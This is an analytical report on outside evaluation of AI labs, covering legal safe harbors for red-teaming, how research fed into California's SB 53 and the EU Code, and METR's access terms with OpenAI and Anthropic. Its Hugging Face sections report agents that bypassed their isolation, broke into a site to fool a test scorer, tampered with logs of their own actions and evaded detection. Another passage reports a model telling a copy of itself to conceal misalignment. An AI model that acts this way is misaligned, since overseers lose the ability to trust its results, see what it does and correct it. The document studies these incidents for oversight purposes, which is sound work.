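Findings on open models can also apply to closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by first developing them on an open model. But attacks don't always transfer, and when one fails to, that doesn't show the closed model is safe.

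Open weights still don't give outsiders everything they need. LAION points out that the developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma released the weights without disclosing the training data. Licenses can also restrict researchers. Meta's license for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

### The legal risks of testing without permission

For closed models, testing can put a researcher's access at risk. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that major companies' terms of service prohibited much of the research that exposes weaknesses, such as getting past a model's safeguards. Companies could sue researchers or close their accounts, often without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts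 during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work.

Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorized access to a computer, which a company could argue includes manipulating its model. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works. How these laws apply to tests of AI models is unsettled. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

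Longpre and colleagues report that researchers delay work, choose less sensitive subjects or share findings only with friends because they don't know how a company will react. They learned this from informal talks with colleagues, and acknowledge that they did not hear from people who were deterred from the research entirely. The effect could therefore be larger than they describe.

They propose that companies make two voluntary commitments:

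- **A legal safe harbor** would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith.
- **A technical safe harbor** would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

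Approval by a third party would protect independence because a lab could no longer favor friendly researchers. The University of Michigan's role as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data is a precedent. But a lab could still weaken the arrangement by choosing only a few partners and leaving out its critics.

A company's promise would not protect anyone from criminal charges. This is a serious problem for research on abuse images, because asking a model to produce them can be a crime even as a test. AI Forensics avoided part of the problem by studying images that Grok had already made for other users. Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for such tests.

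### When to tell the company

A safe harbor usually requires researchers to report a flaw privately and keep the details confidential for a fixed period, often 90 days. Computer security researchers have long used this approach, called coordinated disclosure. Buolamwini and Gebru adapted it for Gender Shades by giving the companies about seven weeks' notice before the press coverage. They did not need the companies' permission to publish.

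Advance notice gives a company time to fix a problem before others can exploit it, which was the basis of LAION's complaint about Stanford. But users remain exposed until the problem is fixed, and a company that controls the publication date can postpone bad publicity, though a fixed deadline limits how long it can delay.

Anthropic's policy on security flaws gives the company more discretion. Researchers may not reveal a flaw to the public or a third party without notice from Anthropic, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing.

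### Which labs protect outside researchers

OpenAI read an early draft of the safe-harbor proposal and, before the proposal was published, extended its existing legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research." Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but thought its scope was still unclear. At the time, Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, such as work on unauthorized access to accounts, and kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

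Progress after that was slow. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Labs had programs that helped outsiders with costs, but these did not necessarily give them permission to test. Anthropic, for example, offered safety researchers $1,000 or more in free model use but still applied its standard usage policies, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025).

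In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organizations with security researchers, launched a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if someone else takes legal action against them. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop's report on the launch named no frontier lab that had adopted it. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control through their own programs. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network by application and decides which ones to use for each job, so these testers are closer to commissioned assessors than to outsiders.

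## Whose research has shaped laws and government decisions?

Influence on a law is harder to trace than influence on a release, because a bill goes through many drafts and legislators may read several studies that recommend the same thing. Comparing drafts is a good place to start. A study may be the source of a provision that first appears after the study recommended it. If a bill from before the study already contained the provision, the study can't be the source, though it may have helped keep the provision in later versions.

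Citations and testimony show that legislators knew about a study, but not that it changed their decision. Legislators who already want a law will cite research that supports it. Timing is also weak evidence of influence. In January 2025, METR argued that AI models can be dangerous before their public release. That September, California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. METR may have influenced that provision, but other researchers had made the same argument.

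### The California Report and SB 53

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom then asked three experts to help California find an effective approach: Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

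In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended an approach they summarized as "trust but verify," in which developers would disclose more about their models and other people could check those disclosures. They took no position on any particular bill.

The work was highly relevant because Newsom, who would sign or veto the next bill, had asked for it, and it came out while the legislature was still in session. It was also independent of the labs in important ways, since no lab commissioned it and the contributors wrote in a personal capacity. But it was less independent of Newsom, who chose the group's leaders just after vetoing a stricter bill that Li had publicly opposed. Li also runs an AI company, World Labs.

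The group worked mainly from public evidence, including the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on how much they disclosed. On average, they scored 47% for information about risks, 31% for safeguards and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. This outside index still relied partly on the labs, because it scored reports that the developers submitted.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 early in 2025. At first it contained protections for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. On July 9, three weeks after the final California Report, Wiener announced amendments based on the working group's recommendations, which added duties to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Newsom signed the bill on September 29. The law's opening findings name the working group, and the governor's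 office described the law as building on the group's report.

This is strong evidence that the report mattered, but a comparison with SB 1047 makes its contribution look different.

| Subject in the California Report | In SB 53 | In SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety and security practices | Kept: large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes |
| Disclosure of tests before release | Kept in part, as summaries | In part |
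| Protection for whistleblowers | Kept, mainly for employees who work on serious risks | Yes |
| Reporting of harmful events | Kept, but only for four kinds of critical incident | Yes |
| A way to update the law's thresholds | Kept in part: a state agency recommends changes each year | Yes |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | Left out | No |
| Disclosure of how developers acquire data | Left out, though a 2024 law covers some training data | No |
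| Disclosure of how people use models | Left out | No |

SB 53 kept only subjects that SB 1047 had already covered, at least in part, so the report does not seem to have put an entirely new kind of duty into law. Its main influence was probably on which existing proposals became law. The report made a detailed case for transparency, and SB 53 kept SB 1047's transparency rules while dropping its shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The report also gave Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, a respectable reason to sign SB 53. But politicians like to credit professors for their decisions, and Newsom might have signed a milder bill anyway.

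The omissions from SB 53 show that citing a proposal may do little to get it into law. Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor for independent evaluation, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for one. Bommasani and colleagues cited that work and supported the idea, but SB 53 has no such protection. The law also does not require developers to disclose how people use their models, even though developers had scored worst on this. A summer draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before the final vote.

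SB 53 also narrowed the idea of incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a system that could reveal harms nobody had predicted, so they advised against requiring regulators to list every harm in advance. The law instead lists the incidents developers must report. That makes the duty clearer for companies, but the state is less likely to learn about a new kind of problem.

### The independent chairs of the EU Code

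Academics had a more direct role in the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or in some other way.

In September 2024 the European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting of the code. Most came from universities or nonprofits. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including model providers, academics and civil society groups. The final code came out on July 10, 2025.

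These chairs wrote the text themselves, whereas an academic who testifies or publishes a report depends on officials to use the work. The Commission still had to approve the code and companies could refuse to sign it, so the chairs had a reason to write rules that most labs would accept. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained in April 2025 that model providers had privileged access to the process through their own workshops with the chairs.

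Changes between the drafts are consistent with that complaint but don't prove it. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that providers of the most powerful models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for providers to consider. The final code names four risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Labs may have asked for the change, or the chairs may have thought that discrimination belonged under other laws.

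The California and EU documents share some contributors. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California Report, was vice-chair for transparency in the EU process. Bengio and Markus Anderljung, another EU vice-chair, reviewed the California draft. This overlap helps explain how similar ideas reached both places within three months. It also means the documents' agreement is not independent confirmation that the ideas are right.

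### How safety frameworks became law

The safety framework, which is central to both SB 53 and the EU Code's safety chapter, came from a lab and an assessor working together, not from the academics. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general description of such policies and explained why it found them promising. Anthropic had already thanked ARC Evals for helping with its policy.

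Other companies followed, partly because governments asked them to. By February 2025, METR's list of companies with published frameworks included Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. METR's staff profile of its president, *Chris Painter*, says he "helped shape" the industry's policies. METR has an interest in that claim, but its early publication and Anthropic's thanks support it.

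| Date | Step | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy, and METR describes the general approach | The company itself |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks | Nobody, apart from public pressure |
| July 2025 | Signatories of the EU Code must write and follow a framework | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
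| September 2025 | SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework | California's attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The favorable reading of this history is that labs tested a practice and lawmakers adopted it once they could see that it worked. A legislator in 2023 could not have known which capabilities to test for or how a company would connect a test result to a safeguard. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic had used its framework to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The law also makes it harder for a large developer to abandon a promise quietly, because the developer must publish and explain any important change to its framework.

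On the critical reading, the labs wrote their own standard and the state agreed to enforce it. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its risk thresholds but lets the developer choose them, so a company can comply by following a lax framework. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and SB 53 does not forbid such a clause.

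Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the bill would formalize practices that it and other labs already followed. A critic could say that such a law requires too little. A supporter could reply that it binds labs that might otherwise drop those practices under competitive pressure.

The critical reading is more convincing on how much risk is acceptable, because California's SB 53 lets companies decide that themselves. It is less convincing about the rest of the law, since the fines, the duty to report incidents to the state, and the legal protection for employees who report dangers did not come from labs' frameworks. The EU Code also goes further than SB 53 by requiring signatories to justify to a regulator how much risk they accept.

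Labs can also speak to lawmakers directly. In June 2026 a Google vice president and the head of the Frontier Model Forum testified at a House hearing on AI and cybersecurity, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at a Senate hearing that September on an incident involving his company's agents.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

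In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on July 21. A week later, METR published a list of what a thorough outside investigation of such an incident would require. According to The Decoder, METR said investigators would need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for signs of similar behavior.

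OpenAI gave METR part of this access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to answer their questions and give them more data. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another.

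OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and METR concentrated on the last week. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. The company limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100.

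METR concluded that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed at learning how the test's automated scorer worked in order to fool it, rather than at stealing the answers. Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions. METR warned that the data were incomplete and that its analysis relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

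METR published its report on August 26, about six weeks after the attack. It wrote that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledged that worries about discouraging labs from inviting investigators had affected its judgment in drafting and editing the report, though it stood by its conclusions.

### What Washington did with the report

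Some of the political response came before METR had published anything. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" to let federal authorities halt AI models, as Reuters (2026) reported. A bipartisan group of six House members also proposed mandatory security audits by accredited auditors. On July 31, *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), hosted by the advocacy group Public Citizen, called for a congressional investigation. METR's findings could not have prompted these measures, though they could strengthen the case for them.

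California's SB 813, a bill on independent verification organizations, was also advancing around the time of the report, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. But legislators had introduced it in 2025, long before the attack.

METR's report did reach individual members of Congress quickly. On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal cited it in a letter to Altman (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He described how the agents had coordinated and tried to avoid detection, and asked whether OpenAI had withheld information from METR and Redwood. He argued that the affair showed the need for mandatory independent audits under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. He had already proposed that bill, so METR's report gave him new evidence for an existing position.

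The limits on METR's access became as politically useful as its findings. In his letter, Blumenthal cited The New York Times and complained that OpenAI had allowed the investigators only one week of data. This slightly overstated the restriction, because OpenAI's dates covered 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed came from the final week. Fortune (2026) reported a similar criticism from Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation this way. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and called for a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony.

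Outsiders without privileged access also found evidence that METR's report had not covered. According to Blumenthal's letter, researchers discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site for weeks. Blumenthal used these publicly accessible posts, along with the transcripts that only OpenAI could provide, to question whether the company had disclosed the full extent of the problem.

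OpenAI used METR's work too, when Representative Greg Casar asked the company for its logs of the incidents. Its August 31 reply cited the assessments by METR and Redwood, among other material, according to a follow-up letter from Casar's office. Casar called the reply insufficient because it did not include the logs. An outside report can therefore inform lawmakers, but a company can also offer it in place of the original evidence.

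Senator Josh Hawley took the most direct government action. He opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and attributed it to findings in the company's own internal report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That report drew partly on METR's investigation, so METR may have contributed indirectly. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details.

### The Senate hearing

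Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on the threat from AI agents on September 30. Painter (2026) said in his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, that policymakers needed reliable facts about what researchers had observed in AI systems. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Painter gave senators METR's main figures and told them the attack was "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to cheat on the test.

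Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter called for companies to disclose more about incidents and about their models' capabilities, while Hawley wanted developers to be strictly liable for damage. METR's investigation established facts about the agents' behavior, but it did not show that liability was the right remedy. Senators combined those facts with their own views about companies' responsibilities. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, supplied more of the legal argument. He told the hearing that existing negligence and product liability laws might apply, and urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

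Two other witnesses had ties to Apollo Research. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, recommended independent evaluations throughout development, a policy that could bring Apollo more business. Daniel Kokotajlo, who sits on Apollo's board, testified as head of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) argued that automated AI research could produce groups hundreds of times larger than the group of about a thousand agents that attacked Hugging Face. He had resigned from OpenAI partly to speak more freely, and he needed no lab's approval to make this argument.

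Lab research also reached the hearing through Apollo. In the post *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) cited Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Only Anthropic could have produced that figure. Hobbhahn used it to argue that capabilities were advancing faster than the methods for controlling them.

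The senators accepted that the incident was serious but disagreed about what to do. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that slowing American companies would help China. Ruben Gallego doubted that China would let AI agents operate without restrictions when it restricted the internet so heavily. This dispute was about Chinese policy, not the behavior of OpenAI's agents, so METR's evidence could not settle it. There is no evidence yet that the hearing led to a new law.

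### Calls for regulation after the November findings

On November 5, METR published an assessment that bore more directly on whether to slow AI development. After 11 weeks with privileged access, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

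METR was less alarmed about the immediate danger than some of its readers. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk, so lawmakers had to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

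The findings spread quickly. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the faster pace with calls to slow down from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the report had led many people to expect major advances sooner. He also raised the possibility of stopping the labs.

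NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that some people in the field called for new regulation of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors. It linked to posts by Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was already a prominent supporter of AI regulation, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Bores had joined Wiener and an Illinois legislator in asking AI companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). METR's findings gave supporters of regulation a new argument, but there is no sign yet that the findings changed a government decision.

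### Speed, access and visible effect

| Route | Time taken | Evidence available | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics: the California Report | 12 months from Newsom's request to SB 53 | Published research, public records and expert comments | A law that names the working group in its findings |
| Labs and partners: safety frameworks | Two years from Anthropic's first policy to SB 53 | Labs' own tests and experience of using the policies | Legal duties in California and a central part of the EU Code |
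| Assessor with access: the Hugging Face investigation | Six weeks from the attack to METR's report, and five more to its testimony | Internal transcripts and conversations with staff | Questions from Congress and testimony, but no law that can be traced to it |

METR produced detailed evidence fastest, but the academics and labs had more effect on the law. Access doesn't explain the difference, since the California group had less of it than METR. That group had a governor waiting for its advice and a bill that could include it. The labs had years to turn their policies into something legislators could copy. METR answered an urgent factual question, but Congress had no agreed bill ready for its findings.

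The comparison is also unfair to METR because its findings are recent. California passed SB 53 only after a vetoed bill, a commissioned report and another year of work. At that pace, a similar law based on the Hugging Face investigation would not pass until well into 2027.

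## Can an assessor that needs a lab's permission disagree with it in public?

METR needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and most outside work on unreleased models needs a lab's permission too. An assessor usually signs an agreement with the lab before it sees anything private. The agreement can limit what the assessor examines, how long it has and what it may repeat, and it can specify who approves the report. An assessor may also change what it writes because it wants to be invited back.

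METR acknowledged such limits early on. After it ran informal pilots with labs, some people took it for an auditor. METR replied that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight or accountability. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said in an interview that METR had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no formal authorization to alert anyone if it found something worrying. People rely on audits partly because they expect to hear about bad results, which METR could not promise to disclose.

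### How confidentiality agreements shape a report

In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential information and trade secrets, not approve or reject METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

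OpenAI's legal right mattered because METR's main conclusion relied partly on private information. METR wanted to know whether the models OpenAI might build in the next six months could become dangerous. It used the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected the trend to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it considered too low for the dangers it was studying.

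The projection assumed that OpenAI might use similar models internally for 60 days before releasing them. METR chose that number itself. It later received confidential information that made it more confident in its forecast, but readers cannot see that information.

METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR published a summary of these answers and said it had assumed they were true without verifying them. If one of the answers had been false, METR could have reached a wrong conclusion without making a mistake itself.

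On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the version METR had received four days earlier was the final one. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, on November 14. Earlier in 2025, METR had also complained of limited time to test OpenAI's o3 model. A schedule this tight can weaken a report even if the lab never asks for a change to the text.

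Limited access also affected METR's choice of subject, without OpenAI having to forbid anything. METR left out the risk of the model sabotaging work inside OpenAI, partly because a convincing assessment might require much deeper collaboration with the company.

METR tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on much the same terms and reported detecting a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The report also mentioned incidents inside OpenAI, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI had to approve the text, so it evidently did not use that power to remove everything embarrassing.

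But the cheating also made METR more dependent on OpenAI's evidence. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incidents, but added that ordinary testing before a release cannot show whether a later model has merely become better at evading the monitoring.

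OpenAI used its approval power on METR's gpt-oss review to require one material edit, the removal of a comparison between drafts of OpenAI's paper. Anthropic's terms gave Anthropic similar powers. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, unpaid and with 10 business days of access to the model. It based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording. Readers can't tell which words were Anthropic's.

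### The Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated more freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published in May 2026. According to the report, each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each lab, and the lab decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the labs a draft a week before publication, only to notify them, though it made minor edits in response to their comments.

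None of the four labs could veto the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which had required it to submit some reports for approval. The assessment was also not tied to any model release, so it did not have to fit a launch schedule.

The labs kept two other important powers. A lab could leave the project silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its private information. The public therefore can't tell whether a fifth lab joined and then withdrew. Each lab could also redact or anonymize information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. Some details that supported METR's main claims were removed without any notice in the text.

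METR also held back some criticism itself. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the labs, and it objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. METR explained that its work depends on strong relationships with the labs and that this had affected the project's design and smaller decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

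These reasons are partly convincing. A careful writer might cut a claim that is both weak and marginal even if no relationship were at stake. The offer of a silent exit may also have helped bring four competitors into a process that had no established template. However, if METR required stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, the report as a whole would be too favorable even if every sentence were true. The missing comparisons are also a loss, because a government or a customer may need to know which lab has the weakest safeguards.

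METR said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The report could inform the public about the industry in general, but it was a poor way to expose a particular lab.

### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

The best evidence that an invited assessor can disagree in public comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In the earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to the review, Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could judge whether the redacted passages mattered.

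In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published one review of the original February text and another of a revised version it received on March 3. Readers could compare the two to see what had changed.

METR disagreed with Anthropic more seriously in May 2026, over whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with this evidence.

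- **The answers were too coarse.** The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.
- **The wording may have encouraged low answers.** The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed a higher safety level. The table with the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
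- **Anthropic questioned only some of the answers.** Five employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely." Anthropic followed up with those five, which could have pressed them toward lower estimates, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure.
- **Employees may misjudge AI's effect on their work.** METR's earlier trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can estimate this accurately.

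METR also criticized Anthropic's reasoning, which focused on whether AI could fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields without explicitly arguing that AI research would be automated first.

One of METR's objections concerned a factual error. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five employees it followed up with never directly answered the question. Only someone with access to Anthropic's private correspondence could have found the error. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement, so it dropped the objection from an updated version of its review. METR published both versions and recommended the original, which kept the criticism on the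 record.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had done so. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion and asked for much more information. Most of this evidence came after the release. In METR's view, Anthropic's conclusion was right, but the argument it published in February did not establish it.

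The review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. METR began on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and finished both versions on April 27. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR's advice could still improve Anthropic's next survey. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

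Anthropic could veto the review or redact sensitive information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Anthropic redacted nothing and allowed publication. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This was a useful safeguard, because outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

### The early warning threshold

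METR next disagreed with Anthropic about how close Anthropic's models had come to a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR said in its November review that Anthropic's July models posed low risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

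Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's private report was less certain than its public one. The private report's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

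The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates, but a company that says it is below a threshold sounds safer than one that says it may have reached it. METR could expose this difference in tone because Anthropic had shown it the private report and let it describe the contents. Anthropic also controlled the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the recent changes to its safety framework.

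By this time METR had better terms with Anthropic. In May it had said it wanted to limit labs' review of its reports to redactions, with no general right of veto. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

Anthropic heavily redacted METR's accompanying assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to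 Brinsa.

The change in terms was not complete. On October 20, METR had published a review of another section of the same risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments did not change METR's conclusions. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR staff in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

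The table compares the labs' powers with what METR reported about their use.

| Work by METR | Lab's power over the public text | What METR reported | METR's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI could block conclusions based on private information | No change to conclusions or tone | Low risk from the two dangers studied |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Labs could redact their information or leave silently, but had no veto | Some supporting details removed | Concerned four labs together |
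| Anthropic on automated research, May 2026 | Veto and redaction | No redactions | Very low risk, but inadequate evidence in Anthropic's report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | OpenAI could block conclusions based on private information | No change to conclusions or tone | Frequent cheating, but below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic could edit the summary | METR approved the final text | A preliminary assessment |
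| Anthropic on automated research, November 2026 | Redaction, which METR could disclose | METR described redactions important to its conclusions | Low risk, but early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

### Do voluntary evaluations mainly serve the labs?

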